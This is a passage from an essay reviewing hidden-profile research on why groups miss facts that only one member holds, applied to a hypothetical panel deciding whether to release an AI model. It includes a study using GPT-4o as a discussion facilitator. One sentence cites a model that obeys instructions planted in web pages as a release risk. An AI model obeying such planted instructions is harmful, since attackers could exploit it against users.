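Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt attribute the harm from ordinary discussion to groups exchanging too little information overall, rather than to a bias towards shared facts. This fits the earlier point that removing the bias would not by itself bring out all four reviewers' concerns.

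### Hearing the same fact several times

People may also favour shared facts when they have no initial preference to defend. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, start from the observation that people learn more from what they encounter more often. Repeating a fact adds no evidence, but it strengthens the impression, and people fail to correct for this. Groups repeat shared facts more than unshared ones, so shared facts would come to dominate the judgment of even an open-minded member.

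In the first experiment, 84 participants listened alone to a recording about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Everyone heard every fact. Applicant D had the best record and A the worst, but the recording repeated some facts in slightly different words to make B sound best. Some participants heard a warning not to let repetition influence their ratings. The ratings below run from 0 to 100.

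| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different good / bad facts | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 2 | 6 / 2 |
| Good / bad statements, counting repeats | 5 / 5 | 7 / 3 | 4 / 6 | 6 / 4 |
| Average rating without repeats | 46 | 46 | 59 | 60 |
| Average rating with repeats, no warning | 51 | 56 | 49 | 55 |
| Average rating with repeats, after the warning | 47 | 60 | 52 | 55 |

Repetition erased D's lead of about 14 points over B, and the warning didn't restore it. In this experiment, a different speaker made each repeat, so listeners might reasonably have taken it as confirmation from a second person. In a second experiment, with 54 students, the same speaker repeated the fact. D now scored higher than B, but repetition distorted the ratings about as much as before.

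A more specific warning worked better. In the third experiment, some participants learned that the speakers had selfish motives, such as keeping out an applicant who would compete for a parking space. They rated D well above B (66 against 53), while participants without this warning rated B slightly higher. But the warned participants still rated C no higher than B, although C had the better record. Both groups recalled repeated facts about twice as often as unrepeated ones. Participants with the most lopsided memories didn't have noticeably more lopsided ratings, so repetition probably doesn't skew ratings by making people forget the unrepeated facts.

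These experiments show that repetition can distort a judgment without any preference or discussion. But the list experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues suggests that repetition may sometimes contribute little when a real group fails. The worse candidate's six good points appeared on all three lists, whereas each of the best candidate's nine good points appeared on only one. The lists therefore mentioned a good point 18 times for the worse candidate and nine times for the best, yet 14 of the 18 people who read them before choosing picked the best. Repeated points are easier to notice when reading than when listening, so repetition probably does more harm in a long meeting than in a written file.

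Repetition could also help a concern that only one member raises. Fiedler and colleagues consider giving rare arguments more discussion time than common ones, but think this would fit poorly with the spirit of democracy. That objection matters less for a panel whose job is to find faults in a product.

### The information asymmetries model

Brodbeck and colleagues combine several of these causes in their information asymmetries model. Members may bargain over preferences instead of exchanging facts. They may also mention and repeat shared facts, and facts that support their preference, more than others, and give them too much credit when judging them. Each fault makes members learn less from each other however the facts are divided, but the model predicts worse decisions only in a hidden profile.

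The faults also make each other worse. Bargaining tends to end a discussion early, while shared facts dominate it most. A member who thinks little of a contrary fact is less likely to bring it up. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003), in *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*, found that participants preferred to discuss and ask for facts that supported their existing choice. Some of what looks like shared-information bias may therefore result from members' preferences.

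Time pressure encourages bargaining. Gigone and Hastie's groups made an average of 36 judgments in 56 minutes, or about one every minute and a half. Raters resolving a long queue of disputed outputs may work at a similar pace.

The causes are easier to tell apart by considering what would happen if each acted alone. The last row adds the repetition account, which came after the model.

| Cause | What would go wrong | What should prevent it |
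|---|---|---|
| Early bargaining over preferences | The group adopts the initial majority's option before most facts come up | Continuing the discussion after a majority appears |
| Shared-information bias | Decisive unshared facts stay unmentioned, though the group would choose well if it heard them | Having each member state what only he or she knows |
| Preference-consistent evaluation | People choose wrongly even with all the facts, but only if they have already formed a preference | Learning all the facts before forming a preference |
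| Uncorrected repetition | People choose wrongly even with all the facts and no preference, if they hear one side's facts more often | Putting each fact once on a common list |

Faulmüller and colleagues suggest separating the causes by independently varying whether members form a preference and whether group processes can operate. Their second experiment covers most of the combinations, but it lacks groups whose members each know only some of the facts and have no preference yet. Testing such groups would show how much harm discussion does by itself, but they may be hard to create, since people start leaning towards an option as they read.

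The model predicts that a remedy aimed at one fault will often disappoint because the others remain. Brodbeck and colleagues drew this conclusion from earlier successes and failures, so those cases can't also test it. One result they already knew of shows the pattern. In *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) made members take turns arguing for each option. The groups discussed more shared and unshared facts. With practice, they mentioned more unshared facts, but their decisions didn't improve significantly.

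The model mostly covers bias in discussion and thinking, and leaves out the finding that groups exchange too little information of every kind. Two of its four authors, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, have since revised it. Their 2012 paper, *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, adds the intensity of discussion and thinking to the bias in each.

### Imagining that the decision has failed

If the problem lies partly in how individuals think, a remedy has to address that as well as the group's discussion. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) tested one such remedy, which they call mental simulation, in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. It builds on the premortem, a planning exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. In mental simulation, members imagine that the decision they have just made has turned out badly, list possible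 reasons and consider what would have prevented the failure, after which they can change their minds.

The reasoning is that people work harder to explain a failure they treat as certain than one they treat as possible. A panel that leans towards release would imagine that the model had been withdrawn after a month and ask what went wrong. The leak the privacy reviewer knows about would then be a good answer to that question, rather than an objection to what everybody wanted. In two studies with a hiring task, mental simulation improved both the exchange of information and the quality of decisions.

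In *Moving the Frame Forward*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, Nicholson (2019) reports that the exercise helped both groups and people deciding alone. The thesis also includes a meta-analysis of the individual preference effect, the tendency to stay with a wrong first choice despite having all the facts. It compares men and women on the quality of their decisions, their confidence and their difficulty in correcting a wrong choice. Nicholson concludes that the effect takes different forms in men and women, but this doesn't establish how much of groups' failure the effect explains.

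A remedy of this kind can look better in a hidden profile than it would in ordinary use. The first choice in a hidden profile is nearly always wrong, so anything that makes members doubt it will tend to help. A release board doesn't know whether its first choice is wrong, and imagining failure will produce reasons to doubt a good model too. The exercise therefore has to overturn wrong first choices without overturning correct ones. Brodbeck and colleagues wrote in 2007 that nobody had published evidence that remedies for hidden profiles do harm where there is no hidden profile, but they agreed that researchers still needed to look for it.

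### How much is left for discussion to explain

Faulmüller and colleagues used their second experiment to estimate this. A quarter of the people who had formed a misleading preference found the best candidate once they had all the facts. Imagine groups of three such people, with nothing wrong in how they exchange information. If the majority decides, at least two members must be right, which happens in

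3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 16%

of groups. If one member who is right can always persuade the others, the figure is

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%.

Just 7% of the real groups succeeded. If groups decide by majority rule, individual preferences explain nearly all of the failures, and the remaining gap of nine points could be chance. If a correct member always persuades the group, individual preferences explain why 42% of groups would fail, leaving a gap of 51 points for discussion to explain.

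Both estimates are based on four successes among 16 people. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 52%. The majority-rule estimate would then range from about 2% to 54%, and the other estimate from about 20% to 89%.

The majority-rule estimate also makes discussion look less important than it is. Its assumption that groups follow their initial majority is realistic, since groups in these experiments usually do, as the Dutch board members did. But when a group outvotes the one member who has worked out the right answer, it has failed as a group, and the estimate counts that loss under individual preferences.

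The estimate that suits an AI panel depends on whether a member can prove the point. The privacy reviewer can rerun the conversation and show the address on the screen, so one person may be enough to settle that the leak exists. Nobody can prove in the same way that the leak is too serious to accept, so the majority will probably decide that question.

A panel can fail because a concern goes unmentioned or because members judge the facts with bias, and the chances of avoiding each failure multiply. Suppose all the concerns come up in 24% of meetings, as they did when each reviewer had a 70% chance of speaking, and a panel that hears them all decides correctly 58% of the time. If panels that miss a concern always choose wrongly, only 14% of panels decide correctly. Removing the bias would raise this to 24%, getting every member to speak would raise it to 58%, and doing both would raise it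 to 100%.

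## The view that members choose what to disclose

The privacy reviewer may also remember the leak, understand how serious it is and decide not to mention it. Perhaps she doesn't want to delay a colleague's launch, or is waiting to see which way the meeting goes. Neither the number of people who know a fact nor the way they judge it explains this kind of deliberate silence.

Researchers running hidden-profile experiments told participants to find the best option together, then assumed that they would cooperate and report their facts neutrally. Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero objected in 2004 that members of real groups have their own goals and choose what to say, how to say it and to whom.

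How a member words a concern can matter as much as whether she raises it. The privacy reviewer could accurately call the leak "an edge case in very long conversations", and a researcher who checks only whether each fact came up would count it as mentioned. The reviewer could instead tell the engineer who maintains the model and nobody on the panel. That may be the quickest way to get the leak fixed, so selective disclosure needn't be selfish, but the panel would still vote without knowing about it.

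Toma and Butera (2015), in *Cooperation Versus Competition Effects on Information Sharing and Use in Group Decision-Making*, review attempts to test this view. They note that in the usual experiments, a member who leaves out a fact may have either hidden it or neglected it. Participants also rarely know which facts only they have, and without knowing that, they can hardly hoard them.

### Racing to name the culprit

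In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera (2009) gave groups of three French students a road accident to investigate. The suspects were a 53-year-old driver, his 17-year-old son, a 27-year-old woman in a second car and a 28-year-old man on a motorcycle. All three members read the same 19 facts, and each had three clues of their own. One knew that the culprit was driving a car, another that the culprit was under 30, and the third that the culprit was a man. Only the son fit all three descriptions, but each member's own clues pointed to somebody else. Members knew which clues only they had, and they kept their sheets during the discussion.

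In half the groups, the goal was to find the best solution together. In the other half, each member's goal was to outdo the others by offering it first. Neither version offered a prize. The first experiment had 30 groups and the second had 28.

| | First experiment: cooperating / competing | Second experiment: cooperating / competing |
|---|---|---|
| Unshared facts as a percentage of all facts mentioned | 65% / 38% | 62% / 34% |
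| Times a member ruled out a suspect whom someone had favoured | 4.2 / 1.6 | 4.6 / 1.4 |
| Groups where at least one member ended with the right answer | 93% / 60% | 85% / 50% |
| Groups where every member did | 93% / 33% | 85% / 22% |

The last row exaggerates the harm. In a competing group, the first member to reach a decision wrote it down out of the others' sight and the discussion ended, so the others couldn't learn from it. The row above is a fairer comparison, and it still shows a gap of about a third of the groups.

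Ending early also left less time to mention anything. In the first experiment, cooperating groups talked for 216 seconds on average and competing groups for 131. The averages work out to about six mentions of unshared facts a minute in cooperating groups and five in competing ones. Competing groups mentioned shared facts about twice as often per minute. The competing students still talked, but they spent more of their time on facts everyone already knew. Toma and Butera suggest this may have been tactical, since a person who talks freely about common knowledge appears to be sharing.

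Mild rivalry was enough to produce these effects. The competing students afterwards rated how tense and adversarial the discussion had been, averaging 2.0 and 3.2 on a nine-point scale.

Across all groups in the first experiment, members mentioned about three-quarters of the unshared facts at least once, but less than half of the shared ones. This reverses the usual shared-information bias, probably because members knew which clues were theirs alone. An AI panel could likewise label the findings that only one member has. The labels would help reviewers who want to inform the others, but they would also show a less cooperative reviewer which findings are easiest to hide.

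Toma and Butera conclude that competition harmed decisions because members ruled out fewer suspects, not because they mentioned fewer unshared facts. With so few groups, this distinction is shaky. The two behaviors also overlap, since a student who says it can't be the woman because the culprit is a man is ruling out a suspect by mentioning an unshared fact.

In the second experiment, mistrust statistically accounted for the competing students' reluctance to mention their own clues and to rule out suspects. But one of the three questions used to measure mistrust was whether students had hesitated to communicate information, which is close to the behaviour the researchers wanted to explain, so some of the association was bound to appear.

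People with something to gain may also lie. Toma and Butera's review describes a 2010 experiment by Steinel, Utz and Koning, in which players had to photograph celebrities and each knew something about where and when the celebrities would appear. Players rewarded for their own photographs shared less and lied more than players rewarded for the group's total. They lied especially about information that only they had, and such lies are harder to catch because nobody else knows enough to contradict them. A panel that can see the test logs has some protection against these lies.

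### How speaking up affects a member's standing

Even a member who has no rival may care what colleagues think of her. Toma and Butera cite research in which group members seemed more capable when they mentioned shared facts than unshared ones. A member who wants to look competent therefore has a reason to repeat what everybody knows, even if she doesn't want to hide the rest.

How disclosure affects a member's standing seems to depend on who is speaking. Thomas-Hunt, Ogden and Neale (2003), in *Who's Really Sharing?*, studied groups whose members had different areas of knowledge, and in which some members had social ties and others were isolated. The isolated members participated more in the discussion and put more emphasis on what only they knew. This improved how others saw them, whereas connected members who did the same lost favour. Connected members also paid more attention to the isolated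 member's unshared knowledge than to each other's.

On a release board, the isolated member might be a reviewer from outside the company, and the connected ones might be two people who built the model together. The builders probably know the most about its faults. If the finding carries over, they also have the most to lose by raising a fault, and each is inclined to overlook what the other says. An outsider risks less by raising an awkward point, but may be listened to without being liked. Thomas-Hunt and colleagues found that members still gave better evaluations to the people with whom they had better relations.

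Being seen as an expert made members more likely to emphasise shared knowledge and other people's unshared knowledge, but not their own unshared knowledge. Similarly, the physicians who led diagnostic teams repeated what others had said. A respected privacy specialist might therefore be good at keeping the language reviewer's concern under discussion while saying too little about her own.

Competition may make experts even more guarded than other members. In a later experiment described in Toma and Butera's review, competing members whom the experimenters had labeled experts shared even less of the information only they held than competing members without the label. Expertise helped only when members had cooperative goals.

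### The wish to be accurate and the wish for a particular outcome

A reviewer can care about getting the facts right and still want the panel to approve release. *Motivated information processing in group judgment and decision making* (de Dreu, Nijstad and van Knippenberg, 2008) presents a model that separates these motives. Epistemic motivation is the willingness to work at understanding a problem thoroughly, and it determines how much new information people look for and how deeply they think about it. Social motivation concerns whether people serve their own interests or the group's, and it determines which kinds of information they attend to and remember.

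Either motive can be present without the other, so the model predicts different behaviour for different combinations. As Levine and Smith (2013) summarise it in *Group Cognition*, people who want to serve the group will follow a directive leader or settle for a lazy compromise if they make little effort to be accurate, but will reason together and attend to each other's ideas if they do make the effort.

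This is hard to apply to a reviewer whose employer wants to release an AI model, because "the group" could be the panel or the company. Toma and Butera's cooperating students shared the aim of finding the culprit, so they served the group by finding the truth. A reviewer who identifies with a company that wants to launch in March may instead serve the group by finding reasons to meet that date. The table extends the theoretical model to this case.

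| What the reviewer wants to serve | Little effort to be accurate | Much effort to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The panel, whose aim is a sound verdict | Goes along with the chair | Reports the leak and asks what others have found |
| The company, whose aim is release | Accepts the reassuring summary | Studies the leak closely, mainly for reasons to tolerate it |
| Her own position | Avoids looking into anything awkward | Learns a great deal about the leak and reports only what is safe |

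The lower right-hand cell is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the panel. In that case, a reviewer's thoroughness only widens the gap between what she knows and what the panel hears, when it would normally improve the verdict. Hiring more careful reviewers or giving them more time to test would not close that gap.

Similarly, encouraging teamwork helps only if the members are working together to reach a sound verdict. If all four reviewers identify with the company's wish to release, they may trust each other completely, share what they know freely and still focus on the same reassuring facts.

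Levine and Smith object that the model puts each person in a single category, whereas people often have several motives at once. Someone may want a particular answer and also want it to be true. They also distinguish wanting the truth from wanting any firm answer, or an answer that suits an existing preference. This seems a more realistic picture of a reviewer late on the day before a launch. Even an honest reviewer may stop investigating once she has an answer that is firm, welcome and reasonably well supported.

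### Waiting for the others to speak

Even a reviewer who wants the right verdict may keep quiet if she expects her colleagues to do so. Suppose the panel releases the model in a tie, so that all four reviewers have to raise their concerns to prevent release. Speaking costs each of them something, such as an uncomfortable week with the product team. Let *V* be the value a reviewer places on a correct verdict, *c* the cost of speaking, and *q* the chance, in her estimation, that any one of the other three will speak. Her concern changes the verdict only if all three of them speak, so speaking is worthwhile when

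*q*³ × *V* > *c*.

If the harm a reviewer expects from speaking is a fifth of the value she places on stopping the release, she will speak only if she puts *q*, the chance that each colleague will speak, above about 58%. At 70%, her concern has a 34% chance of being decisive, so she speaks. At 50%, that chance falls to about 13%, and she stays silent. Her colleagues can reason in the same way, so four people who would all prefer to stop the release may let it go ahead because each doubts that the others will speak.

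Toma and Butera's review compares some hidden profiles to social dilemmas, in which withholding information always benefits the individual more in the short term. The four reviewers have more reason for hope, because each would rather speak if she were confident that the others would. Making colleagues' candour more predictable could therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's preferences. Reducing the personal downside of speaking also helps. If it falls to a twentieth of the value, *q* needs to be only about 37%.

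A reviewer weighs disclosure differently if her concern is serious enough to decide the matter by itself. She doesn't need three colleagues to speak up before her report can count, though she does need them to believe her.

### Failures that motive doesn't explain

Motive can't be the whole cause, because groups also fail when nobody has an obvious reason to hide anything. Lightle and colleagues paid every member for the right choice, yet most groups still missed it. In the list experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues, most people who formed a misleading preference also stayed wrong, though they worked alone and had no one to deceive or impress.

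A defender of the motive view could answer that payment doesn't remove every private goal. A student may care more about looking clever, or about not contradicting a stranger, than about a few dollars. This is possible in groups, but it doesn't explain the people working alone. This answer also makes the view hard to test, because a defender could attribute any failure to a hidden motive. Experiments that change people's goals while keeping the facts the same are more informative.

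Those experiments show that motive can matter a great deal, but not how much of the usual failure it causes. Toma and Butera's accident task removed most other obstacles. Members had their notes, knew which clues were theirs, and could prove the answer by elimination. Because nearly all the cooperating groups solved it, competition could lower the success rate far more than it could in a typical hidden profile, where most groups fail even when they are trying to cooperate.

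AI panels probably fall between these cases, because reviewers can keep their logs but can't prove that a model is too risky to release. Reviewers also have far more at stake than the students did, which could strengthen their motive either to hide a fault or to report one.

### Accountability, protection and independence

If members choose what to disclose, a panel can try to change their incentives. One way is process accountability, in which people expect to have to explain how they reached a decision, whatever its outcome. Scholten, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2007), in *Motivated information processing and group decision-making*, compared groups with and without it. The accountable groups felt a greater need for more information, and they repeated unshared facts and chose the correct option more often. In the statistical analysis, more systematic thinking accounted for the better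 decisions. Groups whose members started with different preferences also did better, unlike the divided groups in the 1985 study.

This is direct evidence for the remedy, but it is more relevant to members' effort than to their loyalty. Accountability made groups return to unshared facts, which helps once somebody has mentioned the leak. A reviewer who wants to protect the launch could still describe a careful process without mentioning the leak. If she has to justify herself to the executive who wants to release the model, accountability may give her another reason to stay silent.

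The benefit of process accountability may also depend on the kind of task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability when the task was fairly simple. It had no such advantage in more complex tasks, where people had to judge pieces of information in combination. Release decisions often require this kind of judgment. For example, a model that reveals addresses and also obeys instructions planted in web pages is more dangerous than the two faults would be separately, because an attacker could use one to exploit the other.

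Holding each member accountable seems to work better than holding the group accountable. *Managing Group Decision Making Processes* reports an experiment with 140 Dutch social science students on groupthink, the tendency of a group to seek agreement at the expense of critical thought. Students showed fewer signs of groupthink when they expected to answer individually than when they expected to answer collectively, though collective accountability was still better than none. A release board could apply this by having every reviewer sign a separate explanation of what they found and how it affected the verdict, so that a reviewer who left out the leak would be personally accountable for the omission.

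Protected reporting is meant to make speaking up less risky. A company could let reviewers report a concern outside the panel and guarantee that doing so won't harm their careers. Anonymity alone would do little to protect the privacy reviewer, because only she knows about the leak, so the report would identify her. The more specialised a panel's members are, the more they depend on protection from retaliation rather than on secrecy.

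A reviewer who is independent of the product team has less reason to play down a fault, because her bonus and friendships don't depend on the launch. But she isn't fully independent if she hopes the company will hire her again. An outsider may also never see the long conversations in which the addresses leak.

None of the experiments described here varied protection from retaliation or independence from an employer, so the findings on competition and social ties support these two remedies only indirectly. The students in the accident task mistrusted each other, not a manager, and the isolated members in Thomas-Hunt and colleagues' study lacked social ties to the group, which is different from being financially independent of it. A company could learn more by having some reviewers report to the product team and others to a separate office, giving both groups the same models with known faults,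 and comparing which faults each group reports.

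## Whether assigned roles and facilitators bring out what one member knows

A reviewer who has nothing to fear from speaking may still leave out the address leak because she assumes somebody else has seen it too. Her colleagues can't ask her about it if they don't know that she tested long conversations. A panel can tackle this by announcing who knows most about which subject, or by having a facilitator draw out each member. Both methods can bring more facts into the discussion, but announced roles have a better record of improving the decision.

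### Public and private roles

In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) had groups of three read a homicide mystery and then choose the guilty suspect. Each member's version contained only some of the clues needed to identify the culprit, but together the members had all of them. The experimenters told some groups which member had additional information about each suspect. They also tried a weaker measure, forewarning individual members that they would receive more information about a particular suspect.

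Groups that knew who had the extra information mentioned more of the unshared clues and were more likely to choose the right suspect. Forewarning had neither effect. A forewarned member could concentrate on one suspect while reading, but the other two members had no reason to ask that member about the suspect. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum conclude that members need to recognise each other's responsibility for particular subjects.

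Announcing the roles could help in several ways. The privacy reviewer can no longer assume that someone else will report the leak, and she knows it will look odd if she says nothing about privacy. Her colleagues know whom to ask. They also have less reason to doubt her for being the only one who saw the leak, since nobody else was checking for privacy problems.

The sampling model gives an estimate of how much the questions alone might add. Suppose the privacy reviewer has a 30% chance of raising the leak unprompted, and each of her three colleagues has a 30% chance of asking what she found. If she always answers when asked, the chance that the leak comes up is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, the same as for a reassuring fact that all four reviewers know. If she answers a question only half the time, the chance is about 57%. If her colleagues don't know about her assignment and so don't ask, the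 chance stays at 30%, unless the assignment itself makes her more talkative.

In this calculation, each additional colleague who knows the privacy reviewer's role helps a little less than the one before. Baumann and Bonner (2013), in *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?*, found a different pattern. They gave one member of each group more information than the rest about a fictional company, and varied how many members knew who this expert was. Groups discussed unshared information much more thoroughly once a majority knew. Their weighting of information improved in two steps, first when one member knew and again when a majority did.

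A board that tells only its chair who has tested what may therefore get some of the benefit when it weighs the facts, but little when it discusses them. Asking members to rate each other's expertise won't show whether the announcement worked, because such ratings followed neither pattern.

Naming one expert doesn't seem to make the other members share more. In *The Impact of Experts on Information Sharing During Group Discussion*, Franz and Larson (2002) compared groups with an identified expert, an unidentified expert or no expert. Experts contributed more information than other members, especially when the group knew who they were, but the other members didn't contribute more when an expert was present. If the board introduces only the privacy reviewer as an expert, it may hear about the addresses and still miss the weak refusals in Portuguese, so it needs to name a subject for each of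 the four reviewers.

This appears to conflict with the finding by Thomas-Hunt and colleagues that members seen as experts didn't put more emphasis on what only they knew. The two results can both be true if experts say more of both what the group already knows and what only they know. An expert who mentions twice as many facts, most of them familiar to the group, has contributed more without emphasizing what only she knows.

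### Whether the others believe the expert

A role can also affect how much a member's information influences the decision. *Information Sharing in Small Group Deliberation* describes two ways to eliminate the common-knowledge effect. One is to give everybody all the information before the discussion. The other, from *Pooling Unshared Information* (Stasser, Vaughan and Stewart, 2000), is to assign expert roles to the people who hold unshared information. When the group knew who these experts were, their information influenced the decision as much as commonly known information did.

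This is a stronger result than getting a fact mentioned, because it suggests that a role can partly make up for the lack of corroboration that makes people doubt a lone report. A role could also make people believe a report that is wrong. Participants in hidden-profile experiments normally receive accurate facts, so they lose nothing by trusting whoever reports them. But a privacy reviewer may mistake an invented address for a real customer's, and a respected title would make her mistake more persuasive, so the panel still needs to see the log.

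Roles can also separate advising from deciding. According to a research summary from the US National Communication Association, a group may be more open to new information when one person makes the decision, because the members don't have to reach consensus. An adviser may also feel responsible for offering a perspective that the others can't.

OpenAI's internal advisory group has half of this structure, because the company's leadership makes the final decision. But if the advisers must agree on one recommendation, they may face the same pressure for consensus as any other group. To get the full benefit, leadership would need to hear from each adviser separately.

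### Instructions and training

Telling a group how to run its discussion takes less preparation than working out who knows what. In *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) reviews three experiments in which researchers told members to withhold their preferences at first and focus on recalling and sharing all the relevant information. The experiments were by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna (1989), Mennecke (1997), and Larson and colleagues (1998), who studied physicians.

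In all three experiments, groups exchanged more shared and more unshared information. Decisions improved among the physicians but not in Mennecke's groups. Stasser, Taylor and Hanna didn't analyse decision quality, so their experiment is evidence only that an instruction can make people say more of what they know.

Klocke suspected that instructions alone were too weak and that people needed to experience the problem. In one form of training, groups of three assembled a jigsaw puzzle in which some pieces were on several members' racks and others on only one. The experimenter then explained that unshared facts are like the pieces only one person has, and asked members to concentrate on introducing new information. The other form dealt with holding on to a first preference. Members first completed a puzzle of a house alone, each in a different colour. When they tried it as a group, only a colour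 that none of them had used would work.

The groups then chose an airline pilot from four candidates, using 40 facts they had memorised. Both forms of training increased how many different facts groups mentioned, but neither led to better choices. Even the training about unshared facts didn't reduce the groups' tendency to repeat and remember shared ones.

The number of facts a group mentioned was almost unrelated to the quality of its choice, with a correlation below .10. Groups did better when their members were less inclined to favour facts supporting their first preference and felt less need to confirm what others had said. But each of the six conditions had only five groups, and Klocke warns against concluding that communication has no effect.

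*Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, Donovan's master's thesis at Purdue University, reports a more encouraging result. Donovan used three phases of work to find the most powerful techniques from earlier research and combine them into a package. In the final test, 44 groups of four students each ran a fictional Hollywood film studio, with or without the package, while another 52 students worked alone. Groups that received the package shared more of the information that not every member started with, made better decisions than the other groups and outperformed the individuals.

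That test compared the whole package with no package, so it can't show how much each technique contributed. One particular member's unshared information statistically mediated the improvement in decisions, and Donovan concludes that some kinds of unshared information may be more critical than others. Counting the facts a panel discusses can therefore mislead, since the panel could double that number and still miss the fact that matters.

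### How much structure helps on average

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 13 studies of structured and unstructured discussion. They counted a discussion as structured if, for example, the experimenters told members to share information or to discuss everything before deciding, or gave them a format designed to ensure that everyone took part. Groups shared more information when discussion was structured (a correlation of .41), and the results varied between studies no more than chance would produce.

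Their analysis also found that discussing unshared information was more closely associated with good performance in structured discussions (a correlation of .46) than in unstructured ones (.34). This doesn't mean that the structured groups performed better. The association may be stronger because structure helps members use what they hear. The difference could also be due to chance, since the estimates come from eight and 14 studies and their 90% confidence intervals overlap (.36 to .56 and .27 to .41).

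These figures imply a modest benefit from structure. For unshared information alone, the correlation between structure and sharing was .44. If structure helps only by bringing out unshared information, and the .46 correlation reflects cause and effect, then structure and performance should correlate at about .44 × .46, or .20. An experiment with 42 groups would detect a correlation of that size only about a quarter of the time.

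In the Dutch board members' experiment, 42 groups reached a decision. Coffeng and colleagues gave about half of the groups one of two procedures. In the first, members drew cards to decide which candidate each would represent, then took turns saying everything they remembered about that candidate, good or bad, without revealing their initial preference. In the second, the group filled in a table, giving each candidate a plus or a minus on ten competencies.

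Three of the 21 groups with a procedure chose the best candidate (14%), compared with five of the 21 without one (24%). Chance could easily produce this difference. Groups with a procedure talked for about two and a half minutes longer. Their members felt they had weighed the pros and cons better, but that feeling is a poor guide to whether a procedure works.

The cards also show that a role can be unrelated to what a member knows. A member who drew candidate B had no more information about B than anyone else, so the others gained little by turning to that member. In the homicide study, by contrast, members could tell from the announced roles who had the missing clues.

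### A facilitator that calls on quiet members

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran a much larger experiment at Microsoft Research, with 1,475 online participants in 281 groups. Five members of each group had ten minutes to discuss three fictional cities by text chat and choose one to host a sporting event similar to the Olympics.

There were ten facts about each city. With good facts counted as plus one, bad facts as minus one and neutral facts as zero, Eldoron scored six, Myloria two and Cragnio zero. But each member saw only some of the facts, and on every member's list Myloria scored three and Eldoron one or two. The lists stayed on the screen throughout, so forgetting can't explain why a member didn't mention a fact. Members couldn't copy and paste the facts into the chat.

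The researchers randomly assigned the groups to one of four conditions. Some groups had no help. Others saw a single message at the start, which said that people might have different information and asked members to encourage everyone to share it. The remaining groups had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Neither facilitator knew anything about the cities, and both had instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to track the pros and cons. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

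| | No help | Message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 70 | 71 | 70 | 70 |
| Extra facts mentioned, out of 30, compared with no help | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups where every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups where the facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

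Only GPT-4o clearly increased the number of facts that groups shared. Its groups didn't send more messages, so each message contained more facts on average. They also spread their attention more evenly over the three cities.

The gain seems to have come from quiet members. The least active member of a group contributed more new facts with GPT-4o than without help, but the most active member didn't. GPT-4o addressed somebody directly in 68% of its messages, often to point out that the group hadn't heard from that person. Human facilitators did this in 25% of theirs, and nearly a quarter of them never did. But these facilitators were ordinary participants, and a trained professional might have been less hesitant to address people directly.

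This is useful for a release board because a chair can call on a silent reviewer without knowing what the reviewer knows. But a member had to add only one new fact to count toward full participation, so a reviewer could meet that standard by reporting a minor formatting error and still keep quiet about the addresses.

Members rated GPT-4o higher than the human facilitators for encouraging people to share and for summarising what they said. They also found it more distracting, and some felt rushed or singled out. Its messages averaged 79 words, a lot to read in a ten-minute chat, compared with nine for the humans. Even so, groups in all four conditions felt about equally productive.

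None of the three kinds of help improved the final choice. With GPT-4o, 23% of groups (about 16) chose Eldoron, compared with 31% (about 22) without help, a difference that was not statistically significant. By a standard calculation, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of 23 percentage points to a rise of six. The experiment doesn't show that the facilitator made decisions worse, but it makes a large improvement unlikely.

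### Why the extra facts didn't change the choice

Part of the explanation is that the extra facts hardly changed the balance of the evidence. Alsobay and colleagues tallied the facts each group mentioned and found that they favoured Eldoron in 60% of the groups without help and in 63% of those with GPT-4o. The facilitator had encouraged members to share what they knew about every city, and many of the added facts may have been about Cragnio or have supported Myloria.

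The larger loss came after the facts were shared, when many groups had enough information on the screen to reach the intended answer, Eldoron, but chose another city. In about 42 of the 70 groups without help, the facts already mentioned favoured Eldoron, but only 22 groups in that condition chose it. With GPT-4o, the figures were 44 and 16.

To see how groups had weighed the facts, Alsobay and colleagues estimated how the choice varied with each city's score. Each additional point for Eldoron was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of choosing it over Myloria, and each additional point for Myloria with roughly half the odds. By these estimates, a group is slightly more likely to choose Myloria even if the facts it has mentioned give Eldoron five points and Myloria three.

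All the members began with a list that favoured Myloria, so preference-consistent evaluation would produce this pattern. The pattern isn't proof of it, because a group that had already chosen Myloria might have spent its remaining minutes listing the city's good points, which would raise Myloria's score without having affected the choice.

Members may also have disagreed about what makes a good host city. Counting good facts gives each one equal weight, but someone who cares a great deal about transport could reasonably rank the cities differently. The experiment had no full-information condition to show how often groups choose Eldoron when every member has all the facts. Some of the gap between 60% and 31% may therefore come from differences of opinion rather than errors.

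### Whether bringing out more facts is enough

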